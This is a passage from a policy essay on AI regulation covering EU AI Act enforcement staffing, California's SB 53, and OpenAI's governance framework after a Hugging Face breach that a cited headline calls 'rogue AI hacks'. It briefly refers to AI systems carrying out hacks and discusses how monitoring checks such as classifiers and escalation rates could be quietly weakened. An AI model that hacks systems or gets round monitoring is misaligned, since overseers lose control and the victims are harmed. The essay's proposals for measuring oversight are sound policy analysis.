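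Its ability to verify the answers is limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, object that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The article also describes a confidential channel through which people who work with AI companies can report violations. These people may be the only ones who know that someone has loosened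 a threshold.

### California's law and OpenAI's response

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies mainly on disclosure. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, its sponsor presented it as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

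The Hugging Face breach exposed a large gap in California's SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't apply to the breach. The law's focus on catastrophes may partly explain this. OpenAI's framework, which the company wrote partly to comply with SB 53, focuses on harms on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Failures of runtime checks will usually do far less harm, but these are the failures a regulator would most like to hear about early.

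*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the breach. A tougher law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the company could keep expensive monitoring without worrying as much that a rival would save money by doing less. Some brokers supported the SEC's market access rule for a similar reason.

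SB 53 gives whistleblowers less protection than its supporters advertised because late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Much may still depend on how California implements the law, which is the subject of *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* about two months before the breach, to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The company commits not to deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high. When it accepts a risk, it records its reasoning and foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. A large cut in monitoring could well be one of those conditions.

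Changes to the framework go through OpenAI's legal department, and the company presents important ones to a safety committee of its foundation's board. It publishes these changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. It also decides every six months whether to update the risk report for each of its most capable models.

These procedures protect the framework better than the checks it describes. The framework mentions classifiers, automated detection and human review, but gives no figures for how much traffic they cover or how often they are allowed to be down. OpenAI could halve the share of conversations that a classifier escalates, and the framework's description of its monitoring would still be accurate. The framework also applies only "in some cases" to models that OpenAI uses internally, and the worst gap in OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 was in internal work.

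Regulators could require companies to report a few numbers for each important check, such as its coverage, its escalation rate and the hours it was unavailable. Companies could give these figures to the regulator in confidence if they worry that attackers could learn from them. The regulator would then ask about a sudden fall in coverage, even if nobody at the company had described the change as removing a check.
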